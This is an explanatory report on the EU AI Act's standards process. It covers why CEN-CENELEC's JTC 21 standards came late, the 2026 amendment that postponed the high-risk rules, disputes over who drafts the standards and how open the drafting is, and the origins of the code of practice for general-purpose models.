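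The decision appeared in the Official Journal's L series, which is for legislation. The Commission used to list harmonised standards in the C series, which is for information and notices, but moved them to the L series after a 2016 court ruling about its responsibility for the standards.

If a member state or the European Parliament believes a cited standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it aims to cover, it can lodge a formal objection. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. The presumption lasts only as long as the reference stays on the list, and the annex to the draft advises users to check the list frequently. If the Commission withdrew the reference, the CV firm could keep using the same procedures but would have to show for itself that they satisfy Article 17.

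## Why the standards came late and how the law was changed

The Commission cited EN 18286 almost a year and a half after its target date for the whole set of AI Act standards. By then the EU had changed the Act's timetable, because the high-risk rules were about to apply and firms had no cited standard to follow.

### The promised dates

| Promised date | Who gave it, and when | What happened |
|---|---|---|
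| 30 April 2025 | The Commission, in its first request of May 2023 | Missed |
| 31 August 2025 | The Commission, in its second request of June 2025 | Missed; the first public enquiry opened two months later |
| "2026" | CEN and CENELEC, in April 2025 | One standard by October 2026 |
| Third or fourth quarter of 2026, for the first standards | The JTC 21 secretariat, in September 2025 | Met, with EN 18286 |
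| Fourth quarter of 2026, for the main standards | The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, in October 2025 | All except EN 18286 still in development on 21 October 2026 |

The August 2025 deadline was out of date before the Commission formally set it. In April 2025, Kroet reported in the Euronews article *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* that CEN and CENELEC had been working towards August 2025 but had just postponed the date to 2026. Two months later, the Commission still wrote August 2025 into its decision. By the end of that year, its officials were publicly calling the standards "long-overdue", according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

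The next table gives the last recorded step for each of the other drafts that support the request. It draws on ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) and the newsletter's February 2026 issue. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) produces the newsletter with JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness. The date for risk management comes from the cover of the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and the entries for July 2026 come from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. According to the European Parliament, all of these drafts were still in development in October 2026.

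| Draft | Subject | Last recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public enquiry, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229 | Logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness | Commission review before enquiry, early 2026; in development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Preview by the Commission, November 2025; in development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June 2026; in development, July 2026 |
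| prEN 18284 | Datasets | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June 2026; in development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating computer vision | Committee draft due November 2025; in development, July 2026 |
| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging (joint project with ISO/IEC) | Enquiry closed 10 February 2026; in development, July 2026 |
| prEN ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluating language systems (joint project with ISO/IEC) | Approved with comments by February 2026; in development, July 2026 |

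JTC 21 also reorganised prEN 18229 in the first half of 2026. Portail Qualité's July list divides it into three parts instead of two, one each for logging, transparency and human oversight, and has no entry for accuracy and robustness. The list covers only "major" standards, so the committee may have moved accuracy and robustness to a draft not on the list.

CEN and CENELEC will almost certainly miss the fourth-quarter 2026 target for the full set of standards. The drafts on bias and datasets were not due to reach the Commission until June, and they would then need the Commission's comments, an enquiry of about three months and final editing.

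### Why the work took so long

In September 2025 the JTC 21 secretariat explained the delay to officials from the member states. In slides that the Council of the EU circulated, it gave three reasons: the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, consensus took time, and many of the experts who had joined were new to drafting. Smith, the standards expert, gives similar reasons and adds that the standards bodies had limited resources.

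Smith points out that the Commission wanted standards in areas where there was no state of the art to write down. The order in which the drafts matured supports this. The draft on quality management, a field with decades of practice, came first, while the experts on bias and datasets were still reworking their drafts at a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026. But the newness of the subject cannot be the whole explanation, because Smith's examples of late European standards include the cement standard, EN 197-1, whose revision has taken more than ten years.

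The committee's size is harder to assess. Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, describes JTC 21 as the largest and most inclusive committee anyone in the field has seen, with hundreds of experts from 35 countries. Other counts are lower, with ETUC reporting that the committee's spring 2025 survey went to 195 eligible participants and the secretariat's slides mentioning organisations from more than 20 countries.

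A larger committee can write more text, but each additional expert may also raise objections, and the time goes into settling comments. An editor proposes an answer to each comment, any expert who disagrees can ask for reconsideration, and the working group then goes through those requests in meetings. According to ETUC, in November 2025 the risk management group had finished with the requests on two clauses of its draft and was working through those on a third. Newcomers probably raise more objections that lead to no change. The secretariat seems to have thought so too, since it asked the national standards bodies to support their new experts and to make sure that comments were of high quality and reflected a national consensus.

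There is less evidence on how labour affected the delay. CEN and CENELEC do not employ the people who write the drafts, who mostly do this alongside their normal jobs. This probably slowed the work, and the secretariat told the member states that it was allocating further resources. However, neither the secretariat nor Smith gives figures for staff or hours.

Neither of them mentions the timing of the Commission's request, which may have mattered more than any of this for the quality management standard. The early request was meant to give the committee a head start, but it gave almost none for this standard. The standard took 21 months from the approval of its work item in October 2024 to its final approval. The first request had allowed 23 months, so a committee that started at once could have come close to the April 2025 deadline. But the work item was approved 17 months after the request,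 and for most of that time the Act was not final. According to ETUC's December 2024 newsletter, the Commission was still amending its request then to link it to the articles of the final Act and to settle the definition of risk.

Smith also reports heated disputes among the experts over working methods, participation rules and governance. He was writing in about autumn 2025, when the first draft was going out for public comment, and placed the disputes in "recent months". If they began that late, they cannot explain the two missed deadlines, though they may well have slowed the work since. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it had urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with "the challenges being faced within JTC 21", but did not specify them.

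The Commission's checks also took time. JTC 21 finished its risk management draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, but the public enquiry did not open until May 2026. Some of the roughly five months in between went on approving a revised scope.

### The emergency measures of October 2025

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all of the two organisations' standards work, intervened twice in the autumn of 2025. On 30 September they stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request. The freeze lasts until the requested standards have completed their public enquiries and the working groups have dealt with the comments.

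JTC 21 had a lot of other work. Portail Qualité counted 35 standards in development at the committee in July 2026, far more than the Commission's request needs. By then the committee had published a standard on the competences of professional AI ethicists, which is not among the Commission's ten subjects, while the risk management standard was still a draft.

At their meeting of 14 to 16 October, the boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Normally a working group develops the text itself. It would instead receive each of these six drafts from the drafting group "for information and final comments", according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*.

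The boards also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard straight after a positive vote in the public enquiry, without the Formal Vote. Normally the committee uses comments from the enquiry to improve the draft before the Formal Vote. Under the shortcut, JTC 21 would address them only in the next version of the standard, which it would begin preparing immediately after publication. In the meantime, the Commission could cite the uncorrected version and firms could rely on it.

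Some experts in the working groups objected to the measures. ETUC reports their concerns only in general terms, but Smith describes the underlying conflict as between meeting the Act's deadline and producing sound standards with broad consensus. The worry is understandable, because a consumer advocate with one seat in a working group can argue over a sentence while the group is writing it, but has far less influence if a handful of other people write it and send it round for final comments. An objection in the enquiry might then change nothing for years.

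The boards replied that they had a duty to balance timely delivery against inclusiveness, transparency and consensus. They had consulted the EU-funded organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and environmental groups. They called the measures "exceptional and temporary" and said every draft would still go to its working group and then to an enquiry open to all national members and stakeholders. JTC 21's chair also drew up an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account.

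This is a reasonable defence of the drafting group, since someone has to produce a complete text and the national bodies can still vote it down. It is a weaker defence of the shortcut, because an open enquiry is worth much less to the people commenting if the committee cannot act on their comments before publication.

The quality management draft was the first test. The working group had agreed on it unanimously on 14 October, the day the boards' meeting began, but the national bodies then rejected it in the enquiry. According to ETUC, the draft fell short on both the number of members in favour and the population-weighted count, and it drew 1,288 comments. The committee scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March 2026 to deal with requests for reconsideration, and the standard went through a Formal Vote after all.

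So the shortcut saved no time for EN 18286. The episode also supports the objectors. If a few more countries had voted yes, CEN and CENELEC could have published the draft unchanged and left all 1,288 comments for the next version. The working group's unanimity also did not predict what the national bodies would accept, which is a reason to be careful with drafts from an even smaller group.

### Why the Commission did not write its own rules

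Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications instead of relying on the committee's standards if two conditions are met. First, the Commission must have requested harmonised standards, and the standards bodies must have refused the request, missed the deadline, or delivered standards that do not comply with the request or do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. Second, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a suitable standard, and the Commission must not expect to publish one within a reasonable period. A firm that follows common specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a cited standard.

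The first condition was met when CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline of 31 August 2025, but probably not when they missed the April 2025 deadline, because the first request had not asked for harmonised standards. This might be why the Commission set an August deadline that they had already said they would miss, though that is speculation. Whether the second condition was met is debatable, since the boards were promising standards for the end of 2026.

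The Commission chose not to use the power. It told the Ombudsman that it was "not planning to develop common specifications" at that stage. It valued standardisation as a way to reach specifications that reflect the state of the art and a consensus among industry and society, and it preferred to keep supporting JTC 21. It added that any alternative would have to be available by the time the duties applied, then August 2026.

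The Commission would also have faced practical obstacles, although it did not mention them. It would have had fewer people than JTC 21 and the same lack of established practice on subjects such as bias. Reviewing JTC 21's drafts had occupied about a dozen officials, and writing specifications is much more work. Taking over the drafting might also have discouraged the experts who were still doing it.

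The Commission talked about guidance instead. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews in April 2025 that it might consider "temporary alternative solutions" to help providers comply. The Commission again said in its reply to the Ombudsman that it could issue guidance to fill the gaps. The CV-screening firm, for example, could learn from guidance how the Commission reads Article 10, but following it would not give the firm a presumption of conformity. Smith doubted whether such substitutes would satisfy either the Commission or industry.

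JTC 21 also began a technical report explaining what each standard would cover and how the standards would fit together, partly so that organisations could prepare despite the delays. In July 2026 that report was still in development too.

The Commission has ruled out common specifications for now, but it said it would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that failed its assessment.

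### From a conditional start to fixed dates

In November 2025, with neither standards nor substitutes in place, the Commission proposed changing the timetable through the Digital Omnibus on AI. ETUC's December 2025 newsletter summarised the proposal as linking the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. Once the Commission decided that enough support was available, the rules would apply six months later to systems for the purposes in Annex III, such as hiring, and twelve months later to systems in regulated products. If the Commission made no such decision in time, the rules would apply anyway, on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

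The legislators removed the condition and kept only the two final dates, which are now in Article 113 of the Act, as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| | Proposal of November 2025 | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the rules | A Commission decision that enough support is available, or the final date if that comes first | The date alone |
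| Annex III systems, such as hiring tools | Six months after the decision, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products under Annex I | Twelve months after the decision, 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

The change makes the timing more certain. Under the proposal, the CV firm would have had to watch for a Commission decision and might then have had only six months to comply. Now it can plan for a fixed date, which is also the latest the proposal would have allowed, because a decision could only have brought the rules forward. The change is worse for the people the rules protect. Job applicants, for example, could have had the Act's protection from the middle of 2027 if the standards and guidance had been ready by the end of 2026.

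Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, 25 days before the high-risk rules would otherwise have applied on 2 August. The European Parliament's briefing gives the adoption date as 29 May, which cannot be right if Parliament voted in June.

In recital 40, the legislators attributed the postponement to the "delayed availability of standards, common specifications, and alternative guidance" and the late establishment of national authorities, and concluded that keeping the old date would have raised costs too much. CEN and CENELEC were responsible only for the standards. The Commission could have written the common specifications and the guidance itself, and the member states had to set up the authorities.

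### Other changes to the high-risk rules

The regulation also lightened some duties. All small and medium-sized firms, probably including the CV firm, can now use a simplified form of quality management that was previously limited to the very smallest firms. The Commission can no longer impose a binding template for monitoring products after sale. It must instead publish guidance, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

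For AI in regulated products, the legislators narrowed the term "safety component", which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. According to the recitals, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it only makes a product more convenient or efficient. Software that assigns lifts to floors purely to shorten waiting times would therefore seem to have no safety function.

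Machinery is now almost entirely outside the main regime. The Commission must instead add corresponding AI requirements to the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until AI standards are cited under the machinery law, manufacturers can use those cited under the AI Act. The Commission also gained the power to limit particular AI Act duties for other products whose own laws already give equivalent protection.

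Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU only gave itself more time. She also considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive. Her criticism of the changes is too harsh in the case of machine makers, who now have a different regime. It is closer to the truth for the CV firm, which must still manage risks, check its data and provide for human oversight, but 16 months later than planned.

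The regulation may even add to the standards bodies' work. Recital 21 calls on the Commission to request, "without undue delay", further standards for firms that must comply with both the AI Act and a product law. The new standards are supposed to build on the cited AI Act standards, most of which do not exist yet.

### Whether the new dates leave enough time

Recital 40 also states that the Commission should ensure that support for compliance is in place in due time. Article 113 has no provision for delaying the rules again if that support is late.

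EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of its public enquiry to citation, which gives a rough idea of how long the remaining drafts need. At the same pace, the risk management draft, which went to enquiry in May 2026, would be cited in spring 2027, at least six months before the rules for hiring tools apply on 2 December 2027. A draft that enters enquiry after 18 December 2026 would be cited after the rules apply.

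The October 2025 shortcut could move that cut-off to about May 2027, because EN 18286 took 20 weeks to get from the end of its enquiry to the close of the Formal Vote. But a draft qualifies only if the national bodies approve it in the enquiry, and they rejected the draft on quality management, which was probably the easiest subject. If the standards on data and bias are late again, the CV firm will have to rely on the wording of the Act and any guidance the Commission has published by then to show that it complies with Article 10.

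## Who writes the standards and who can see the drafts

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names of the experts who write the AI standards or of their employers. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argued that large technology companies dominate the work. In July the group complained to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints of maladministration by EU institutions. On 25 November 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration but asked for more transparency.

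### How an expert gets a seat

Most experts enter JTC 21 through a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that an expert's company or organisation pays the body's membership fee and can then ask for a place in the national delegation. CEN and CENELEC do not employ the experts, so the experts or their employers mostly cover the cost of their time.

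Universities can use the same route. In *Standards development for the EU AI Act*, White and Larsson (2025) told colleagues at Lund University that any employee could get involved, since the university's AI network had supported membership of the Swedish committee SIS/TK 421. They wanted far more academics to take part and saw opportunity costs as one obstacle for civil society groups.

Joining through national bodies favours large firms. A company can join the national body of every country where it has a branch, so a multinational can place colleagues in several delegations, while the CV-screening firm with one office can join only one. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that large companies also pay consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office. Consultants do not have to declare publicly whom they represent, and the other participants at meetings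 hear only a name and a country.

The Commission reportedly left ETSI out of its request because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there. But national membership does not keep such companies out of JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory identified four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei on the committee, as well as two from Amazon and at least one from Google.

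Experts in the working groups that draft the text speak for themselves and their employers, not for their countries. Dornier recalled experts defending comments from another country's expert who worked for the same company. An anonymous participant described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. These are the recollections of a few people, most of them critics, so they do not show how often this happens. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, also told the campaign group that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit organisations.

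National standards bodies can reject a draft that a working group supports, as they did with the quality management draft. But many of the companies in the working groups are also members of those bodies.

### Consumers, workers, small firms and the environment

Under Regulation 1025/2012, the EU funds four organisations to represent interests with little money of their own, and all four follow JTC 21. The table is based on the European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman. The grants are yearly averages for standards work in every field, not only AI.

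| Organisation | Represents | Role in JTC 21 | EU grants per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized firms | Leads Working Group 2 | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | Has experts in all working groups; co-chairs the task group on inclusiveness | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | The environment | Seems to monitor the work without joining technical discussions | €833,000 |
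| ETUC | Workers | Chairs the task group on inclusiveness; active in several working groups | €366,000 |

Together the grants come to about €4.2 million a year. The Commission's evaluation of the regulation found that EU funding covers most of what these organisations spend on taking part, but that long procedures, costs and a lack of standardisation skills still hold them back. Other groups, including 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit, take part without this status. Some experts can get EU funding through StandICT.eu.

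These organisations have more influence than one would expect from their numbers. By leading Working Group 2, for example, SBS can make sure the group hears every objection. But only the national bodies vote, so the organisations still have to persuade them. The quality management draft contained only a recommendation to consult workers.

### What participants may disclose

Members of JTC 21 can find its minutes and membership list on an online platform that requires a login. Under the internal rules of CEN and CENELEC, members should not pass working documents to anyone outside the bodies involved.

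The code of conduct also limits what participants may say about one another. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes it as forbidding them to reveal "the identity nor the affiliation of other participants", and one source at a non-profit felt unable even to discuss who was on the committee. The full sentence, which the European Commission gave the Ombudsman, applies only when a participant uses information that is not in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure if the other person consents. It does not stop experts from announcing their own membership, as many do on LinkedIn.

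Even participants cannot look up one another's employers on the platform, because the list shows only which national body appointed each expert. A participant who wants to know whether two speakers work for the same company has to ask them or search online.

The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) gives data protection and copyright as the reasons for withholding minutes and the list of participants from the public. It suggests that anyone interested can register with their national body and ask to take part. This is little help to a job applicant or a journalist who wants to know who is writing the standard on bias, though it may work for a company with staff to spare. Anyone who joined would also be bound by the confidentiality rules.

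In May 2025 the campaign group asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, also without success. The Commission answered in August that its digital department did not receive agendas and minutes "directly" and held no documents showing affiliations. Yet five officials in the AI Office unit that follows the work can log in to JTC 21's folders, and the Commission had written in January that the committee uploads its minutes to the platform after each meeting. The Commission evidently does not count being able to read a document as holding it. The group could have asked for a review of this answer but did not.

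Outsiders can read and comment on a nearly finished draft through their national body during the public enquiry. About 500 people subscribe to the inclusiveness newsletter, and in autumn 2024 Hallensleben published an overview of several dozen JTC 21 work items, which he called highly unusual for a standards committee. Outsiders still cannot see who asked for a clause or who had one removed.

### Two counts of the members

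There is no official breakdown of the committee, and two very different descriptions of it circulate. ETUC said 195 people were eligible for the committee's questionnaire. The other details of the questionnaire come from the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21's questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published in January 2025 | Launched on 14 March 2025 |
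| Method | Searched online for people who said they took part | Asked participants about nationality, gender and the interests they represent |
| Sample | 143 people | 195 eligible; the Commission gives no number of answers |
| Result | 55% corporations and consultancies, 16% academia and think tanks, 9% civil society | More than half civil society, public authorities, academics and independents |
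| Treatment of consultants | Counted with corporations | No separate figure; some may count as independents |
| Access to the results | Public report | On the platform, behind a login |

The campaign group's sample is large but not random. The European Commission told it in January 2025 that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts, so the group had found at most about 70% of them. If the total was 200, corporations and consultancies would have had 39% of the seats if all 57 missing experts came from outside business, and 68% if all 57 came from business. The true share was probably below 55%, since consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn and officials do not.

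The main unknown about the questionnaire is how many people answered it. A task group led by a trade union confederation sent it out to measure diversity, and civil society members may have been keener to reply than company engineers. If 100 of the 195 eligible people had answered and 55 of them belonged to the non-business groups, "more than half" would be true of the respondents, but those 55 would be only 28% of everyone eligible.

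The two results may also differ because of the categories used. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 54 people from corporations and 24 from consultancies, which leaves 65 others, or 45%. Of these, 23 came from academia and think tanks, 13 from civil society and 29 from neither. If those 29 were mostly officials and similar people, and seven of the 24 consultants had described themselves as independent, most of the same 143 people would have counted as non-business. A self-employed consultant could truthfully choose that description while working for a technology company.

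In January 2025, before it had any official figures, the Commission acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants". But in February 2026 it used the questionnaire to answer the charge that industry dominates, while saying it held no official statistics. Neither statement is strong evidence of industry's share of participants.

The online search is good evidence that a few large companies each have several people on the committee, which the questionnaire result does not show. If their profiles are accurate, four members work for Microsoft, regardless of the committee's total size. The questionnaire could give a better estimate of overall shares if JTC 21 published the number of answers and the full categories. For now, it shows only that many of the people who answered did not describe themselves as representing industry.

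Neither count measures influence. A company that already has an internal policy on bias can offer it as the first draft. Shrishak, who took part in the work for years, told the campaign group that companies that do this can set the terms of the discussion. Karen Yeung and Shaw reach a similar conclusion in a 2025 paper. According to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, they think well-resourced firms can shape standards to suit their commercial interests. They also think the Commission should oversee politically contested digital standards, in the form of common specifications.

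Large companies do not always get the standards they want. Hallensleben said that global companies want European standards to stay as close as possible to international ones, which did not happen with quality management. But the Commission, not the committee, ruled out ISO/IEC 42001, so the case is better evidence about outside supervision than about the balance inside the committee.

The European Commission defends a strong role for industry by arguing that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. This is convincing for test methods but less so for decisions about the right level of protection, which the European Ombudsman calls "broader discretionary choices" in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened her inquiry. An engineer at a software company knows how to measure whether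 a CV-screening tool shortlists women less often, but has no special authority on how large a difference society should accept.

### Whether the law on cited standards extends to drafts

The complaint rests on two judgments of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated a privately written harmonised standard as part of EU law because the Commission's citation gives such a standard legal effects. It also said that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring" and check the final drafts before citing the standards.

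The second judgment, *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), concerns public access to standards. The Commission had refused to give two non-profit organisations copies of harmonised standards they had requested, and a 2021 ruling had upheld the refusal. The Court overturned both decisions (Euronews, 2024). EU law lets an institution withhold a document to protect commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Court found such an interest because the standards formed part of EU law and people should have free access to the law.

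The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law. Anyone should therefore now be able to request a copy of EN 18286 from the Commission, although national bodies still sell it.

Corporate Europe Observatory argues that if standards are law and the Commission plays a central role in making them, the principles of openness and transparency should also cover the drafting. It wants the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It bases these demands on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, which advise on new laws.

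The European Commission replies that a standard has no legal effect until it is cited. It concludes that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions are not part of EU law, and that the 2024 judgment creates no public interest in disclosing them. The Commission adds that it must refuse disclosure because releasing the documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also rejects the expert-group rules, because requiring experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest would exclude employees of companies that provide AI systems.

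The Commission is right that the judgment does not cover drafts, but there could be an overriding public interest in disclosing them for another reason, such as the effect of the standards on fundamental rights. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, points out that the Court took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. There is also a practical case for earlier access, because the committee has finished writing a standard by the time it has legal effect, and members of the public who obtain a copy then can no longer influence the text.

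The commercial argument is also stronger against publishing drafts than against publishing a list of experts' employers. CEN and CENELEC's members sell standards, so a free draft that closely resembles the final text could cost them money, while a list of employers seems unlikely to. The objection about conflicts of interest does not apply to such a list either, since the Commission could ask for experts' employers to be public without excluding anyone.

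### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Anjinho opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. She sent the Commission 13 questions and asked to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations. The Commission had told the campaign group that it was not responsible for the standards' content or for how CEN and CENELEC produce them, which Anjinho found hard to reconcile with the case law. The Commission replied on 12 February 2026. It accepted responsibility for monitoring the process and assessing the final drafts, but left the technical content to the standards bodies.

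In her letter of 30 April 2026, Anjinho wrote that the Commission had clarified how it monitored the work and what it did to include different groups. She still wanted to know whether the Commission could legally require the standards bodies to be more transparent, and how it would handle requests for documents about the drafting. She asked for a meeting on these points before 16 June.

In her decision, the European Ombudsman found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to increase civil society's participation, according to the case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). On transparency, she encouraged the Commission "to use the means at its disposal" to make the standards bodies' procedures more open, and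 issued "a series of suggestions" on how to do so. Two days later, the Ombudsman published a news release titled *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The finding of no maladministration means that the Commission did not fail in its duties by leaving the minutes and the membership list closed. But Anjinho came close to the campaign group's main point when she stressed that transparency matters in all procedures for designing measures that will play a key role in applying EU law, including harmonised standards.

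Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, which regards the internal rules of CEN and CENELEC as their own affair. But the Commission has leverage because it helps fund the standards bodies, decides which standards to cite, and writes the standardisation requests. After the current request expires in February 2027, the Commission could use a later one to ask CEN and CENELEC to publish the employers of the experts who work on a standard.

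Any change will come too late for EN 18286, which the Commission cited six weeks before the decision. A revision of the underlying law could have a more lasting effect. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) called for Regulation 1025/2012 to reflect the special status of harmonised standards as part of EU law. By early October 2026 the Commission had proposed a replacement, according to Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026), written for OpenForum Europe. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the proposal, so it will probably not affect the AI drafts that firms need by December 2027.

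## Why general-purpose models were given a code of practice

The legislators gave providers of general-purpose models a code of practice, so these providers do not depend on JTC 21's drafts. The legislators made this choice in the last weeks of negotiating the AI Act, in closed talks that left no public record. The origin of the idea is fairly clear from documents written before and after the talks, but the reasons for the choice are only partly clear.

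### How the code entered the law

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their use and had no rules for general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Council and Parliament added the chapter on these models later. Their first versions of the chapter had little in common with the final one. The dates of the formal steps in the table come from europeansources.info, an online guide to EU documents.

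| Date | Document | Rules for general-purpose AI | Source of the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Commission's proposal | None | – |
| 6 December 2022 | Council's negotiating position | The high-risk requirements, once the Commission activated them | A further legal act by the Commission |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament's negotiating position | General principles, plus specific duties for "foundation models" | Mostly the law itself |
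| November 2023 | Informal paper by France, Germany and Italy | Codes of conduct and compulsory model cards | Industry at first, European standards later |
| 9 December 2023 | Political agreement | The binding duties now in Chapter V | A code of practice until a harmonised standard exists |

Under the Council's version, frontier models would have come under the same requirements as the CV-screening tool, and probably under JTC 21's standards as well. The Council adopted this first set of rules on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was too little time for 27 governments to negotiate a new category of rules in response. ChatGPT is a much better explanation for Parliament's more detailed rules half a year later.

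Parliament's draft of the law directly set out duties for foundation models, meaning large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. It tied only one of these duties, on environmental impact, to a harmonised standard. It also wanted the AI Office to hold a "regular dialogue" with providers about compliance and "industry best practices for self-governance". This was the closest either institution came to a code before the final talks, but a dialogue would not necessarily have produced a document that providers could follow.

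The idea of a code seems to have come from France, Germany and Italy. In November 2023 the three governments circulated a "non-paper", an informal document that sets out a position without committing anyone to it. They objected to placing foundation models under "un-tested norms" and proposed relying "in the meantime" on "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", together with model cards, which are short descriptions of what a model can do and how its developer tested it. They suggested that European standards could complement these measures later.

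A few weeks later, on 9 December, negotiators agreed on a text that included codes of practice for general-purpose models. Parliament formally approved the Act in March 2024, and the Council did so in May.

The three governments got only part of what they wanted. Articles 53 and 55 of the Act place legal duties on all providers, including those that refuse to sign a code, so the code does not replace regulation. But their proposed order, a code first and standards later, became law. The documentation duties in Article 53 also resemble their model cards, although the Act requires much more information.

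### Which reasons date from the time

The choice has three common explanations: the duties were due to apply soon, technical practice was changing fast, and there were only a few providers. The record supports some of these much more strongly than others.

Lack of time is the best-supported explanation. The non-paper treated codes as a temporary measure, and the legislators set deadlines that no standards body was likely to meet. They wanted the code by 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force, and the duties applied three months later. Even if the Commission had requested standards for models on the day of the political agreement and allowed the same 23 months as for the high-risk standards, the standards would have been due in November 2025, three months after the duties began.

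Documents from the time also mention the speed of technical change, but a wish for up-to-date rules does not by itself favour a code over a standard. In the text that the Council of the European Union published, the legislators wanted codes to "reflect the state of the art" (recital 116) and wrote that harmonised standards are normally expected to do the same (recital 121).

The more convincing version of this argument is that little settled practice existed yet to put in a standard. In recital 116 the legislators gave the codes the basic task of helping to establish a "risk taxonomy", a list of the kinds of systemic risk and their sources, so they evidently did not think an agreed list existed. The three governments' complaint about untested norms also fits this argument, though they used it to oppose binding rules, not standards.

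There is much less evidence for the third explanation, that legislators chose a code because there were few providers. Under Recital 116, all providers of general-purpose models "could be invited to participate", which would be impractical if there were thousands of them, as there may be for hiring software. The small number of providers probably made a code workable, but the legislators did not give it as a reason in either of the two recitals about these codes.

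Some explanations of the code came only after the Act was final. *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act*, an explainer from EU Artificial Intelligence Act written while the code was still in preparation, described it as a tool to "bridge the interim period" before standards for models arrived, which is a fair summary of the law. The European Commission's FAQ on standards calls harmonised standards "similar to the codes of practice" and describes both as practical tools for compliance, which makes the code sound more like a permanent alternative than a stopgap.

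The delays at JTC 21 cannot have been a reason for the code in December 2023, because the committee's first deadline was still more than 16 months away, though they now make the code look like a wise precaution.

### What Article 56 requires of a code

Article 56 is the legal basis for the code. Under it, the AI Office must "encourage and facilitate" the drafting, and may invite model providers and national authorities to take part. Civil society, industry, academia, independent experts and firms that build on the models "may support the process". The article does not specify who writes the code, and the Commission had independent experts write the first one.

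Holistic AI's *Article 56*, an online copy of the amended text, lists what the code should cover. It must deal with at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, including:

- how providers keep their technical documentation up to date
- how detailed the public summary of training content should be
- which systemic risks exist at EU level and, where appropriate, where they come from
- how providers assess and manage those risks, in proportion to their severity and probability.

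The AI Office and the AI Board, which consists of representatives of the member states, must also aim for a code with clear objectives and commitments or measures that serve them, including performance indicators where appropriate. Signatories should report regularly on what they have done. A provider whose models pose no systemic risk can commit only to the duties in Article 53.

The code began as a proposal for self-regulation, but the Commission has more control over it than over the writing of standards. In JTC 21, Commission officials observe and advise, while the national standards bodies decide on the text. For the code, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, decides whom to invite, organises the work and can propose changes later.

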